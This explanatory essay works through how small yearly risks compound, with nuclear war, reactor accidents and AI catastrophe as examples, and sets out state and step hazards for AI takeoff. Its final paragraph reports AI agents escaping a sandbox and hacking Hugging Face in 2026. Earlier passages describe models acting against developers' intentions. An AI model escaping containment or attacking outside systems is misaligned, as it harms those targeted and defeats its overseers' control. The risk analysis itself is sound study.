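# How small yearly risks of AI catastrophe add up, and over what period they should be judged

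## How does a small yearly risk become a large total?

Cumulative risk is the chance that an event happens at least once over a stated period. Flood planners and road-safety researchers use it because many dangers are small on each occasion but recur often. The chance of a crash on any one car trip is close to zero, but people make tens of thousands of trips. The same arithmetic applies to artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that advanced AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They state the chance per year, per century or per AI model, and these figures can't be compared until they are converted to the same unit. A government might also accept a given yearly risk for one year but reject the total it reaches over fifty. Because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, with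 no chance to tighten the rules afterwards, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one occurrence.

### From one year to many

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose for the moment that the period is a year and that the chance is the same every year; call it p. The chance of getting through the first year is then 1 − p. For anyone who has got through the first year, the chance of getting through the second is again 1 − p, so the chance of getting through both is (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n years it is (1 − p)^n, which statisticians call the survival probability. Either the catastrophe has happened by then or it has not, so the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

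cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 30, the survival probability is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the cumulative risk is about 26%. This is less than the sum of the yearly risks, 30%, because the 1% for the thirtieth year applies only if the world survives the first 29 years, and there is about a one-in-four chance that it does not.

Because p is the yearly risk "given that it has not happened yet", the multiplication needs no separate assumption that the years are independent. It does need p to be constant and known. Both conditions can fail, and an uncertain or falling rate gives a different total.

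Using a year as the unit of time is arbitrary. If we divide the year into months, each with a twelfth of the yearly hazard h, the chance of surviving the year is (1 − h/12)^12. If we divide it into days, the chance is (1 − h/365)^365. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. An unrealistically high hazard of 1 per year makes the convergence easy to see, with a survival probability of 0.352 for monthly periods, 0.367 for daily periods, and 0.368 in the limit.

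This version copes easily with rates that change. Surviving several years means multiplying e^(−h) for the first year by the same expression for the next, and so on, and multiplying powers of the same number adds up their exponents. Survival over the whole stretch is therefore e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum of the hazard rates over that stretch. Hence:

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H)

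Hazard rates of 0.2%, 1% and 0.5% in three successive years add up to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.017, which gives a cumulative risk of 1.69%. H has no upper limit, so it is not a probability. A hazard of 2% a year for a century gives H = 2 and a cumulative risk of about 86%. A yearly hazard h corresponds to a yearly probability p = 1 − e^(−h), so h = −ln(1 − p). The two are nearly equal when they are small (a 1% yearly probability is a hazard of 1.005%), and people then use them interchangeably without harm.

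The table gives the cumulative risk for four yearly probabilities that never change.

| Chance per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

In the top row, multiplying the rate by the number of years gives almost the same total as the exact formula. In the bottom row this shortcut fails, because 100 years at 2% would come to 200%. As a rough rule, the shortcut overstates the total by about a twentieth or less when H is below about 0.1, and the error becomes noticeable above that.

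A 1% yearly risk adds up to a 50% total risk after 69 years. The time to reach 50% is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly risk, so it takes about 35 years at 2% and about 690 years at 0.1%. The average wait for a 1% event is longer, 100 years, because a minority of very long waits pulls the average up. This is why a "hundred-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening each year, has a 63% chance of happening within any given hundred years.

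When the yearly risk is constant, the chance of a future disaster does not depend on how many years have passed without one. If the yearly chance of a flood really is 1%, a household that has gone thirty years without one faces the same 26% chance over the next thirty as it did at the start.

### Working backwards, and changing units

A regulator usually has to work backwards, from a total risk that society will tolerate to a yearly rate. Rearranging the formula gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), where p is the yearly rate and P is the tolerable total over n years. To keep a 50-year total under 1%, the rate must stay at about 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. Over a century, the same 1% allows about 0.01% a year, or one in 10,000. For totals this small, dividing the total by the number of years gives almost the same answer, but for large totals it gives a rate that is too low. For example, a 50% chance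 over 50 years corresponds to a yearly risk of nearly 1.4%, while division gives 1%.

A probability can be safely converted from one period to another by turning it into a hazard, multiplying or dividing by the length of time, and turning it back. This works because a hazard, unlike a probability, scales in proportion to time. A risk of 0.1% a month is about 1.2% a year and, if it stays constant, about 70% over a century. A 10% risk per century corresponds to about 0.105% a year, or roughly one in 11,000 a month.

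Converting a per-model risk into a yearly risk requires knowing how many models are released each year. If, purely for illustration, each new AI model carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, four models a year would give a yearly risk of just under 2% and a ten-year risk of 18%. Twelve a year would give a ten-year risk of 45%, although no single model would be more dangerous. This calculation assumes that the danger from AI arrives model by model, which may not be true.

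Independent sources of danger combine in the same way as successive years. The world must survive every one of them, so the survival probabilities multiply and the hazards add. Ten developers who each impose a hazard of 0.1% a year together impose 1% a year. Each can truthfully report a 9.5% risk over a century, but their joint risk is 63%. Adding the ten separate totals would give 95%, which is too high because it counts more than once the cases in which two or more developers would each have caused the disaster. Background risk, the chance of catastrophe from all other causes, is added to the yearly hazard in the same way. If it is 0.1% a year and AI adds 0.5%, the 50-year risk rises from 4.9% to 25.9%. These figures are again illustrative. Adding hazards is exact only for independent sources, and correlated ones need more care.

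### A tenth of a percent a year

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government relies in part on a small yearly risk of extinction. Stern had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of people who will live a long time from now. He saw no good ethical reason to count them for less merely because they come later. The only reason he accepted for this kind of discount was that humanity might die out before they were born. He set the rate at 0.1% a year, in effect assuming a constant extinction risk of that size.

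The welfare of people living in year t then counts in proportion to the chance that anyone is alive in that year, which is e^(−0.001t). The weight is about 90% for people a hundred years from now, so Stern's critics and admirers usually describe the rate as very low, which it is for a discount rate. But if the same rate is used as a forecast, the chance of extinction is 9.5% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. The chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, is about one in 22,000.

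Stern assumed the rate rather than measuring it, so the 9.5% is not evidence about the real danger. The long-run figures are bleak almost entirely because they hold the rate constant for ever. A reader who finds one in 22,000 hard to believe can reject that assumption and still accept 0.1% a year for the present century.

### How people judge the same risk in two forms

A risk of 0.1% a year and a risk of 9.5% a century are the same danger, so a perfectly consistent person would react to them identically. Most people react to them differently, and psychologists have been measuring that difference since the 1970s.

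In 1978, few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suspected that drivers were judging the risk one trip at a time. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At about 800 trips a year, fifty years of driving makes 40,000 trips, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n then gives a chance of about 1% of a fatal accident and 33% of at least one disabling injury. They argued that the risk per trip is too small for people to worry about, and that every safe trip without a belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one. They cited an earlier laboratory game in which players ran a farm and could insure against several hazards, all with the same expected loss and the same $500 premium. Only 33% insured against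 a 0.2% chance of a loss that would cost them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of a much smaller loss.

The 79 participants in the seat-belt experiment, mostly students, were recruited through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and split at random into two groups. One group read the risks per trip, and the other read the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 4 people out of 41 (about 10%) expected the information to change their use of belts. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

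These differences are large, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. Each group also read a short argument with its numbers, which described seat belts as "just not necessary" to the per-trip group and "quite important" to the lifetime group, so the effect of the arithmetic can't be separated from the effect of the advice. The participants also reported only what they expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that the change in attitude would last once people had gone back to making safe trips.

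Later work moved to floods, where official information usually comes as a yearly chance. In two studies, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher's *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006) found that people who read a flood risk stated over a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who read the one-year figure. *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, by De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, examined people's own estimates in an online survey that randomly assigned participants to start either by judging cumulative flood risk or by making choices that involved it. One group of participants severely underestimated the total and went on to make riskier choices, while another moderately overestimated it. So people underestimate cumulative risk on average, but many individuals do not. Giving people the total may not correct these errors, since the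 2025 paper *Narrative visualizations* reports that people tend to find the accumulated figure implausible and distrust the data behind it.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) is the most thorough test of the two forms. Its six experiments leave out the persuasive statements and put some money at stake. In the first, 1,076 people chose fifteen times between a sure loss of $0.45 and a 1% chance of losing $45. (One participant in a hundred, drawn by lottery, played for real money.) Half of them saw the risk as a 1% chance per play, and half as a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. Those who saw 26% were about 12 percentage points more likely to take the sure loss at the outset. A second experiment presented the same choice to 2,076 people as flood insurance, and the gap was about 15 points. In both experiments the sure loss equals the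 expected loss, so neither option is better on average, and the effect cannot count as the correction of a mistake.

The effect mostly did not fade over the fifteen rounds, as Chaudhry and colleagues had predicted. Earlier research had suggested that it might, because people who see the outcome of each round tend to stop attending to stated probabilities. The effect was weaker, about 6 points, among people from flood-prone American counties, but 72% of those who saw only the yearly figure there were already buying insurance, which left less room for an increase. In that sample, the effect also disappeared temporarily just after a flood.

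Stating the risk over 5 years (5%) raised insurance purchases about as much as stating it over 30 years (26%) or 200 years (87%). To find out why, the researchers ran a last experiment with 2,303 people, in which some read a given percentage as a 10-year risk and others read the same percentage as a 200-year risk. The size of the probability mattered, since more than 55% of people insured against a 10% risk over ten years and fewer than 40% against a 1% risk over ten years. The length of time mattered much less than it should have. For totals below 50%, people behaved much the same whether the period was 10 years or 200, even though 26% over 10 years is about 3% a year and 26% over 200 years is about 0.15% a year, a twentieth as much.

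Because people look mainly at the percentage, a yearly figure can make them complacent, and a long-run figure can alarm them out of proportion to the underlying rate. Giving both seems sensible. When Chaudhry and colleagues tried this with the flood-prone sample, the level of purchases was between that of people who saw only the yearly figure and that of people who saw only the 30-year one, though the differences were small and appeared only in a post hoc analysis.

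The period also affected people in a way the mathematics doesn't justify. In the experiment with several time spans, some participants who had read a 5-year risk dropped their insurance in the sixth round after five rounds without a flood. They apparently believed the danger had passed, but the chance of a flood in the sixth round was still 1%.

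## When does the simple calculation mislead?

The participants who dropped their flood insurance after five dry years were wrong because the experimenters had told them the flood rate. Nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war or AI catastrophe, so people have to estimate it, and each year without one gives them a little evidence about it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the right total when p is known, but it can be badly wrong when p is a best guess.

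### Two dangers that both start at 2%

Suppose first that the chance of catastrophe is 2% every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 33% over 20 years and 64% over 50.

Now suppose the danger depends on a fixed fact that nobody knows, such as whether a technology used everywhere has a hidden flaw. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists. If it does, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If it doesn't, the risk is zero. The risk for the coming year is 10% × 20%, which is again 2%. But the total risk over n years is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^n), which can never exceed 10% because there is a 90% chance that no flaw exists.

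| Years | Total at a fresh 2% a year | Total with a 10% chance of a flaw | Next year's risk with the possible flaw, if all these years were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 0.70% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 0.24% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 9.9% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 10.0% | below 0.0001% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds, 100 have the flaw. A flawed world has a 0.8^10 chance of lasting ten years, or about 11%, so after ten years about 11 flawed worlds remain alongside all 900 sound ones. Someone in a surviving world should therefore put the chance of a flaw at 11 in 911, or 1.2%. The risk for the eleventh year is a fifth of that, or 0.24%, because a flawed world has a 20% chance of catastrophe each year.

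The estimate fell over the ten years only because the observer learned something, since none of these worlds became safer. When a forecaster's estimate drops every year, people may be reducing the danger, or the forecaster may be learning that it was probably never there.

The simple calculation can overstate the total risk when several developers share a flaw. If ten AI developers each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. If their risk instead comes entirely from one shared safety method that has a 10% chance of failing everywhere, that chance is only 10%. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between, and the ten individual figures aren't enough to work out where.

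Some kinds of uncertainty put no cap on the total risk. Suppose that the danger depends on who is in power, and that each year has a separate 10% chance of carrying a 20% risk. The coming year's risk is still 2%, but a safe year is no longer evidence about the next one, and the total reaches 64% over 50 years. The long-run total implied by a 2% estimate therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty behind it persists from year to year. Uncertainty about whether anyone can control very capable AI systems probably persists, while uncertainty about whether some company will cut corners under commercial pressure is at least partly new each year.

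### Averaging the rate before compounding it

The simple calculation can give too high a total even when nobody thinks the risk might be zero. A forecaster might think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. The average is 2%, which compounds to 64% over 50 years. The correct method is to compound each rate separately and then average the totals. The 50-year total is 4.9% at the lower rate and 86.3% at the higher one, so the correct answer is 45.6%.

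The gap arises because cutting the yearly rate raises the chance of survival by more than an equal increase lowers it. Cutting the rate from 2% to 0.1% raises the chance of surviving 50 years from 36% to 95%, a gain of 59 points. Raising it from 2% to 3.9% lowers the chance from 36% to 14%, a loss of only 23 points. The chance of surviving n years at a yearly rate p is (1 − p)^n, which is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality, averaging an uncertain rate first overstates the total risk for any period longer than a year. The two methods agree for a single year, and over five years they differ here by only a third of a point (9.3% against 9.6%).

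Over centuries the difference is enormous. A yearly risk known to be 2% leaves about one chance in 24,000 of surviving 500 years, while a risk equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9% leaves 30%. The same effect appears with Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, which left one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Someone who is 90% confident in that rate but gives the other 10% to a rate of 0.001% gets about 9%, some two thousand times higher. Over very long periods the answer depends almost entirely on the probability given to the lowest rates, and there is usually very little evidence for that part of an estimate.

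### What a quiet record can rule out

A long period without a catastrophe is strong evidence against high yearly risks but very weak evidence against low ones. The chance of going sixty years without a catastrophe is 0.2% at a yearly risk of 10%, 16% at 3%, 55% at 1% and 94% at 0.1%. Sixty such years therefore nearly rule out a 10% risk and make 3% look doubtful, but they are only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, favouring it by less than two to one.

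Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has studied nuclear risk, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means a nuclear war. When he wrote, the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row, and he concedes that such a run makes the chance of heads difficult to estimate.

One old answer is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the first toss, the chance of heads after n tails is 1/(n + 2), which after 66 tails is one in 68, or about 1.5%. Treating that as a fixed yearly rate gives a 62% risk of nuclear war over the next 66 years. Laplace's own assumption gives only 50%, because each further year without war would lower the estimate. But that assumption is hard to defend. Few people think a 90% yearly chance of nuclear war was ever as likely as a 1% chance, and anyone who starts with more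 weight on the low rates will end with a lower figure.

Hellman argues that probabilistic risk analysis, a family of engineering methods for estimating the chance of rare failures, can draw more from the record than the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors by studying near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analysts screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail, identified 169 as possible precursors of an accident and judged 52 significant. They then assigned those events a probability of damage to the reactor core. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a core partly melted, ranked highest at 100%, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant ranked second.

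Survival is evidence only about dangers that were present at the time. Ten years without a catastrophe from weak AI systems provide very little evidence about a hazard that begins with much stronger ones.

### Observers who could only have survived

Because an extinction leaves nobody to record it, everyone who looks back at history sees unbroken survival, whether their world was safe or dangerous but lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this distorts estimates of natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these risks from observed frequencies, so on this view they systematically underestimate the likelihood of events that would have left no observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be around to see.

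In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that such histories exist but denies that they cause the alleged bias. Others had compared it to survivorship bias, such as the error of judging investment funds only by the ones still trading, and Thomas argues against that claim.

The disagreement affects the flaw example. By the eleventh year, 89 of the 100 flawed worlds are empty, so a living observer is much more likely to be in a sound one. She should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.2%, and of the next year's risk from 2% to 0.24%. Someone who believes in the bias could object that she was bound to find herself alive in either kind of world, so being alive is no evidence and she should keep the original estimates. But she was not bound to be alive at all. Philosophers make the same point with a prisoner who survives a firing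 squad of fifty marksmen. He could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

This reply seems convincing for nuclear war and AI, because people existed before the danger began and had a forecast to revise. It is less clear for cosmic disasters over billions of years. Nobody held an earlier opinion about those, and the answer depends on how much people can infer from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. In either case, no one can estimate the risk by counting past human extinctions, as hydrologists do with floods, because every possible observer would count zero. Lunar craters and averted accidents are better evidence because survivors can see them. Reactor accidents don't have this problem because they leave many witnesses.

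### Snow's certainty

Several people have publicly made the compounding argument with numbers or dates attached, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the estimated yearly risk may have been wrong from the start, people may have reduced the danger in time, or the estimate may have been right and the world got lucky.

C. P. Snow was an English novelist who had trained as a scientist and worked for twenty years as a government official. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), he told scientists that they knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states built enough nuclear weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He predicted that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and wrote, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going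 off."

Snow's forecast was for a world with no agreement on nuclear tests, an accelerating arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and new countries joining in. The alternative was to restrict nuclear arms, beginning, "just as a token", with a ban on testing. He called restriction a "finite risk" and the unrestricted arms race a certainty of disaster, and said a sane man does not hesitate between them.

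No nuclear weapon went off outside tests in the decade to 1970, and none has since. Snow's conditions had been only partly met. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground tests, but China exploded its first bomb in 1964, and the superpowers went on testing and enlarging their arsenals. Snow's defenders could say that the world took at least the token first step he advised.

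That is a partial excuse, but the implied rate was almost certainly wrong. Even if "certainty" means only 99%, reaching it in ten years takes a yearly risk of about 37%. Six decades without an explosion fit a yearly risk of a few per cent at most, and a limit on where countries could test can hardly have cut the risk that far. The statistical law that Snow relied on supports only the weaker conclusion that a risk which never falls will eventually produce the event. Predicting when requires a rate, and he gave none. The overstatement also helped his argument, because if one choice leads to certain disaster, nobody needs to compare the sizes of the two risks.

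### Hellman's one per cent

In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Hellman estimates that the risk of full-scale nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. He starts with figures that are clearly too high or too low and then narrows the gap. A risk of 1% per day is too high, since war would be almost certain within a year. One in a million per year is too low, since deterrence as practised today would then be expected to last about a million years. He rules out 10% a year because the world has had about sixty years of deterrence without any use of nuclear weapons in war. He also rules out 0.1% a year, which would mean about a thousand years before the expected disaster. Extrapolating from the past, he expects about ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in a thousand years, and a hundred lesser ones like the 2008 war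 between Russia and Georgia. He thinks it implausible that deterrence would last through all of them.

Hellman says that at 1% a year, a child born today has worse than even odds of living out a natural life without a nuclear war that destroys civilisation. Over 80 years the total risk is 55%. But his range reflects uncertainty about a single constant rate, so it matters whether we average the rates or the totals. Suppose that 0.3%, 1% and 3% are equally likely. Averaging the rates first gives an 80-year total of 68%, while averaging the totals gives 56%. If sixty years without such a war then make the lowest rate more likely, the total for the next 80 years falls to 41%. This last step partly counts the same evidence twice, because Hellman already used those years to set his 10% ceiling. "Worse than even" is therefore a fair reading of his numbers, but it is sensitive to how we handle the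 uncertainty, though a 41% risk would still be high.

Other estimates give different yearly rates. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the risk at about 0.38% a year, or 26% over 80 years. An online compilation, *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, lists Hellman's own 2008 range of 0.02% to 0.5% and an upper estimate of 7% from other researchers in 2013. It points out that 7% can't have been the constant rate in the past, since the chance of a war by now would have been 99%. But the record doesn't show whether the rate is closer to 1% or 0.38%, because sixty years without a nuclear war would have a 55% chance at 1% and an 80% chance at 0.38%.

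Vinton Cerf, who helped to invent the internet's basic protocols and is an old friend of Hellman's, doubts that an estimate of the risk of nuclear war is worth having. In their exchange he says that many people find mathematical arguments confusing, that others can twist the figures to suit any conclusion, and that people would still dispute a high number if a study produced one. He thinks any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable. Hellman replies that without numbers we cannot judge between two former US defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, who thought America would need a strong deterrent more or less for ever, and Robert McNamara, who thought nuclear weapons and human fallibility would eventually destroy nations. With a number, both camps would have to say how much risk they accept. Hellman has the stronger argument here, because calling any positive risk unacceptable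 doesn't help us choose between two policies that both carry some. But the two men agree that the present risk is too high and that governments should reduce it urgently.

Cerf attributes the absence of nuclear war to "sheer luck" and gives examples. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on one submarine, the captain ordered the crew to arm the torpedo before somebody talked him out of it. In 2018, the people of Hawaii received a false official alert of an incoming ballistic missile. These cases show that the danger was not negligible. They don't show how close nuclear war came, because having a colleague who could talk the captain down was also a safeguard that worked.

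The simple calculation can mislead when the risk in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (Nye 2022, republished by The Strategist) describes the likelihood of nuclear war as a matter of both independent and interdependent probabilities. Nye, a political scientist, objects to the comparison with coin tosses because one human decision changes the odds of the next. He argues that the chance of war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been higher in 1962. If scares reliably teach caution, the risk falls after each one, and a total based on a constant rate is too high. But dependence between years can also raise the risk. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, October 2022) compares the period before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to pulling the trigger in Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the war itself to pulling it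 once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, this is a jump from about 1.2% a year to 17%.

The war went on for more than three further years without a nuclear strike. At 17% a year, the chance of that was about 58%, so the record so far does not rule out even that figure. Nor do sixty years of peace rule out Hellman's 1%, since at that rate they were slightly more likely than not. The record would look the same if the true rate were several times lower, and nobody can yet say which of the explanations is right.

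### The reactor forecast

Nuclear power is a better test because there are hundreds of reactors and records of their accidents. Official US estimates of accident risk have been both too high and too low. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, according to a forum summary, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500. If the prediction had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5%. The accident could have been bad luck, and the study had not covered that plant's design, but the simplest explanation is that the predicted rate was too low.

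The estimates that followed were much higher. In 1986, soon after Chernobyl, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* put the chance of a core meltdown at one or more of America's 100 plants at about 45% over the next 20 years, citing safety analyses of several US plants. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the Commission saw "about a 50-50 chance" of another severe accident within twenty years. Neither figure was a forecast of an American Chernobyl. The NRC counted an accident as severe if it did substantial damage to the core, whether or not there were serious consequences outside the plant.

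A 45% total means a cumulative hazard of about 0.6. Spread over 100 plants and 20 years, or 2,000 reactor-years, this is 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is close to what experience suggested. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New, Renewed, and Subsequent Nuclear Reactor Risks* compares one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, with roughly 3,100 years of operation by all the other US reactors, a rate of about 3.2 in 10,000. But a single accident is weak evidence for any rate. Even at the 1 in 10,000 that the group derived from the NRC's safety goal, the chance of at least one meltdown in 3,100 reactor-years was about 27%.

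Another official figure is hard to interpret because it comes without a period. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Reitze and Rowe, 1987), an article on nuclear liability law, quotes the former NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino as giving "1 chance in 8" of severe core damage at an American reactor. If he meant over about four and a half years, the yearly risk is the same as for a 45% chance over twenty years. If he meant over twenty years, the yearly risk is less than a quarter of that.

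The twenty years passed without a core meltdown at any American power reactor, and there has been none since. The forecast covered only American plants, so the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 don't count against it. The chance of no meltdown in those twenty years was 55% under the forecast, so the outcome doesn't refute it. At the safety-goal rate of 1 in 10,000 the chance would have been 82%, so the record favours the lower rate by only about three to two. If the higher rate had continued to the present, over roughly 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of no meltdown would have been about 30%.

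Environmental campaigners have pointed to luck, but the near misses they cite suggest that the forecast rate was too high for those years. Greenpeace's *An American Chernobyl* (2006) used the NRC's own documents to count nearly 200 near misses at US reactors since 1986. Eight carried a risk of meltdown above one in 1,000, and the most notorious, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, carried a risk of 6 in 1,000. Even if all eight had been as dangerous as Davis-Besse and the rest just short of one in 1,000, the cumulative hazard over the twenty years would have been about 0.24, against 0.6 for the 45% forecast. The comparison isn't decisive, because the probabilities are the regulator's own and an accident could start without any recorded precursor.

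Part of the gap may be due to risks being corrected over time. In a review of precursor events, the NRC concluded that the probability of core damage had "decreased substantially since the 1970's". But some of that decrease must have come before 1985, and a forecast made that year should already have included it, so correction can't explain the whole gap.

The averages were also shaky. The NRC advised "considerable caution" in relying on averages from the estimates it had submitted in 1985, in reply to a May 1990 letter that proposed a numerical statement about the coming decade. Differences between plants would not distort the total, because the hazards of separate plants add, but an error common to all the analyses would. If the true industry-wide rate were equally likely to be 0.5 or 5.5 in 10,000, the average would still be 3 in 10,000, but the 20-year total would drop from 45% to 38%.

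## Does AI risk grow with time, with each new model, or only once?

A nuclear reactor can melt down on any day it runs, so engineers count its risk per reactor-year. There is no agreed unit like that for AI. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe could mean a risk that continues for as long as the systems exist, a risk that recurs with each stronger model, or a one-time risk that a single transition goes badly. These interpretations lead to very different total risks over fifty years, and to different conclusions about whether slowing AI development would make anyone safer.

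### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is about twice as likely to hit the Earth in the next 200 years as in the next 100 years. A step risk comes from making a transition, and taking twice as long over the transition does not by itself double the risk. Expressed as hazard rates, these are state hazard and step hazard.

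Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group on his book, this was a big reason he considered rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable. If waiting is fairly safe and the transition is dangerous, people gain by taking more time to prepare.

AI systems could carry both state risk and step risk. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, attributes state risk to models in use, which have repeated opportunities to act against their developers' intentions or to help someone misuse them. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, which is dangerous at any speed. Gan compares the two to the dangers of a climb, in which each day at altitude is dangerous and so is each new stretch of ascent. Climbing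 more slowly increases the first danger by adding days at altitude, but it doesn't change the second because the distance climbed is the same.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines the two in one equation. With slightly simpler symbols, it is:

hazard per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month of operating AI at its current capability, v is the speed at which capability rises, and k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff is the period between these two points. S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning models with their developers' goals, examining their internal workings and testing them. Each increase of 0.69 in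 S halves the total hazard.

Suppose h is 0.5% a month, k is 0.10, S stays at zero, and capability rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 18 months. Then v is 1/18 per month, so the step hazard is about 0.56% a month and the total hazard is about 1.06% a month. Over the whole takeoff, the step hazard adds up to 0.10 at any speed, because it is k × v a month for 1/v months, and v cancels out. The state hazard adds up to h/v, which is 0.09 here and grows if the takeoff takes longer.

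Gan's equation makes two simplifying assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that safety knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion, although a good method for monitoring models in use might do nothing about surprises in training a new one. The second is that step hazard per month is exactly proportional to speed, although a fast transition may give people less chance to notice a mistake. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

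### Once, repeatedly or continuously

Some people think the danger comes almost entirely when somebody first creates a very capable AI. A powerful system that cares about human welfare would have a reason to keep that goal, since it would stop pursuing human welfare if its goals changed. Its motives would therefore not gradually drift until they became lethal, and people who survive its creation would probably be safe from it for good. In Gan's equation, k would be large at one level of capability and close to zero at all others, and h would be tiny. The total risk would be about the same over ten years as over a thousand.

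The usual reply is that a safe first system will have successors. It may upgrade itself or design something stronger, and it can make mistakes in doing so, as its human makers could. If each generation carries a 10% risk, the total risk over ten generations is about 65%. But if each safe system halves the risk from the next, the risks run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total never exceeds about 19%. So successors alone are not enough to make the total large. The disagreement is about how quickly the risk per successor falls, and there is no evidence on that yet because nobody has built the first system.

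Others expect the danger to last as long as the systems are running. A model might behave well in nearly every situation but disastrously in a rare one unlike anything in its training. The more copies run, and the longer they run, the more likely it is that one of them encounters such a situation. Successful misuse also becomes more likely over time, because people who want to misuse a model can keep trying.

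A one-time risk can look like a continuing one if a system is flawed from the start but the flaw appears only years later. The total risk would then level off, as in the earlier example of the hidden flaw.

The earlier per-model illustration gave every new model the same chance of catastrophe, however small the improvement. In Gan's equation, the step hazard depends on how much capability rises, so twelve small upgrades carry the same total risk as four larger ones that add up to the same gain. Which approach is closer to the truth probably depends on what goes wrong. A bad training run could happen with any model, large or small. A system is more likely to outgrow its safeguards after a big jump in capability, and small upgrades might even be safer overall because people can test each one against the last.

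The danger from a model can also begin before a company releases it. In 2026 a group of AI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A yearly risk estimate based on the number of public releases would leave out any danger from models inside the laboratories.

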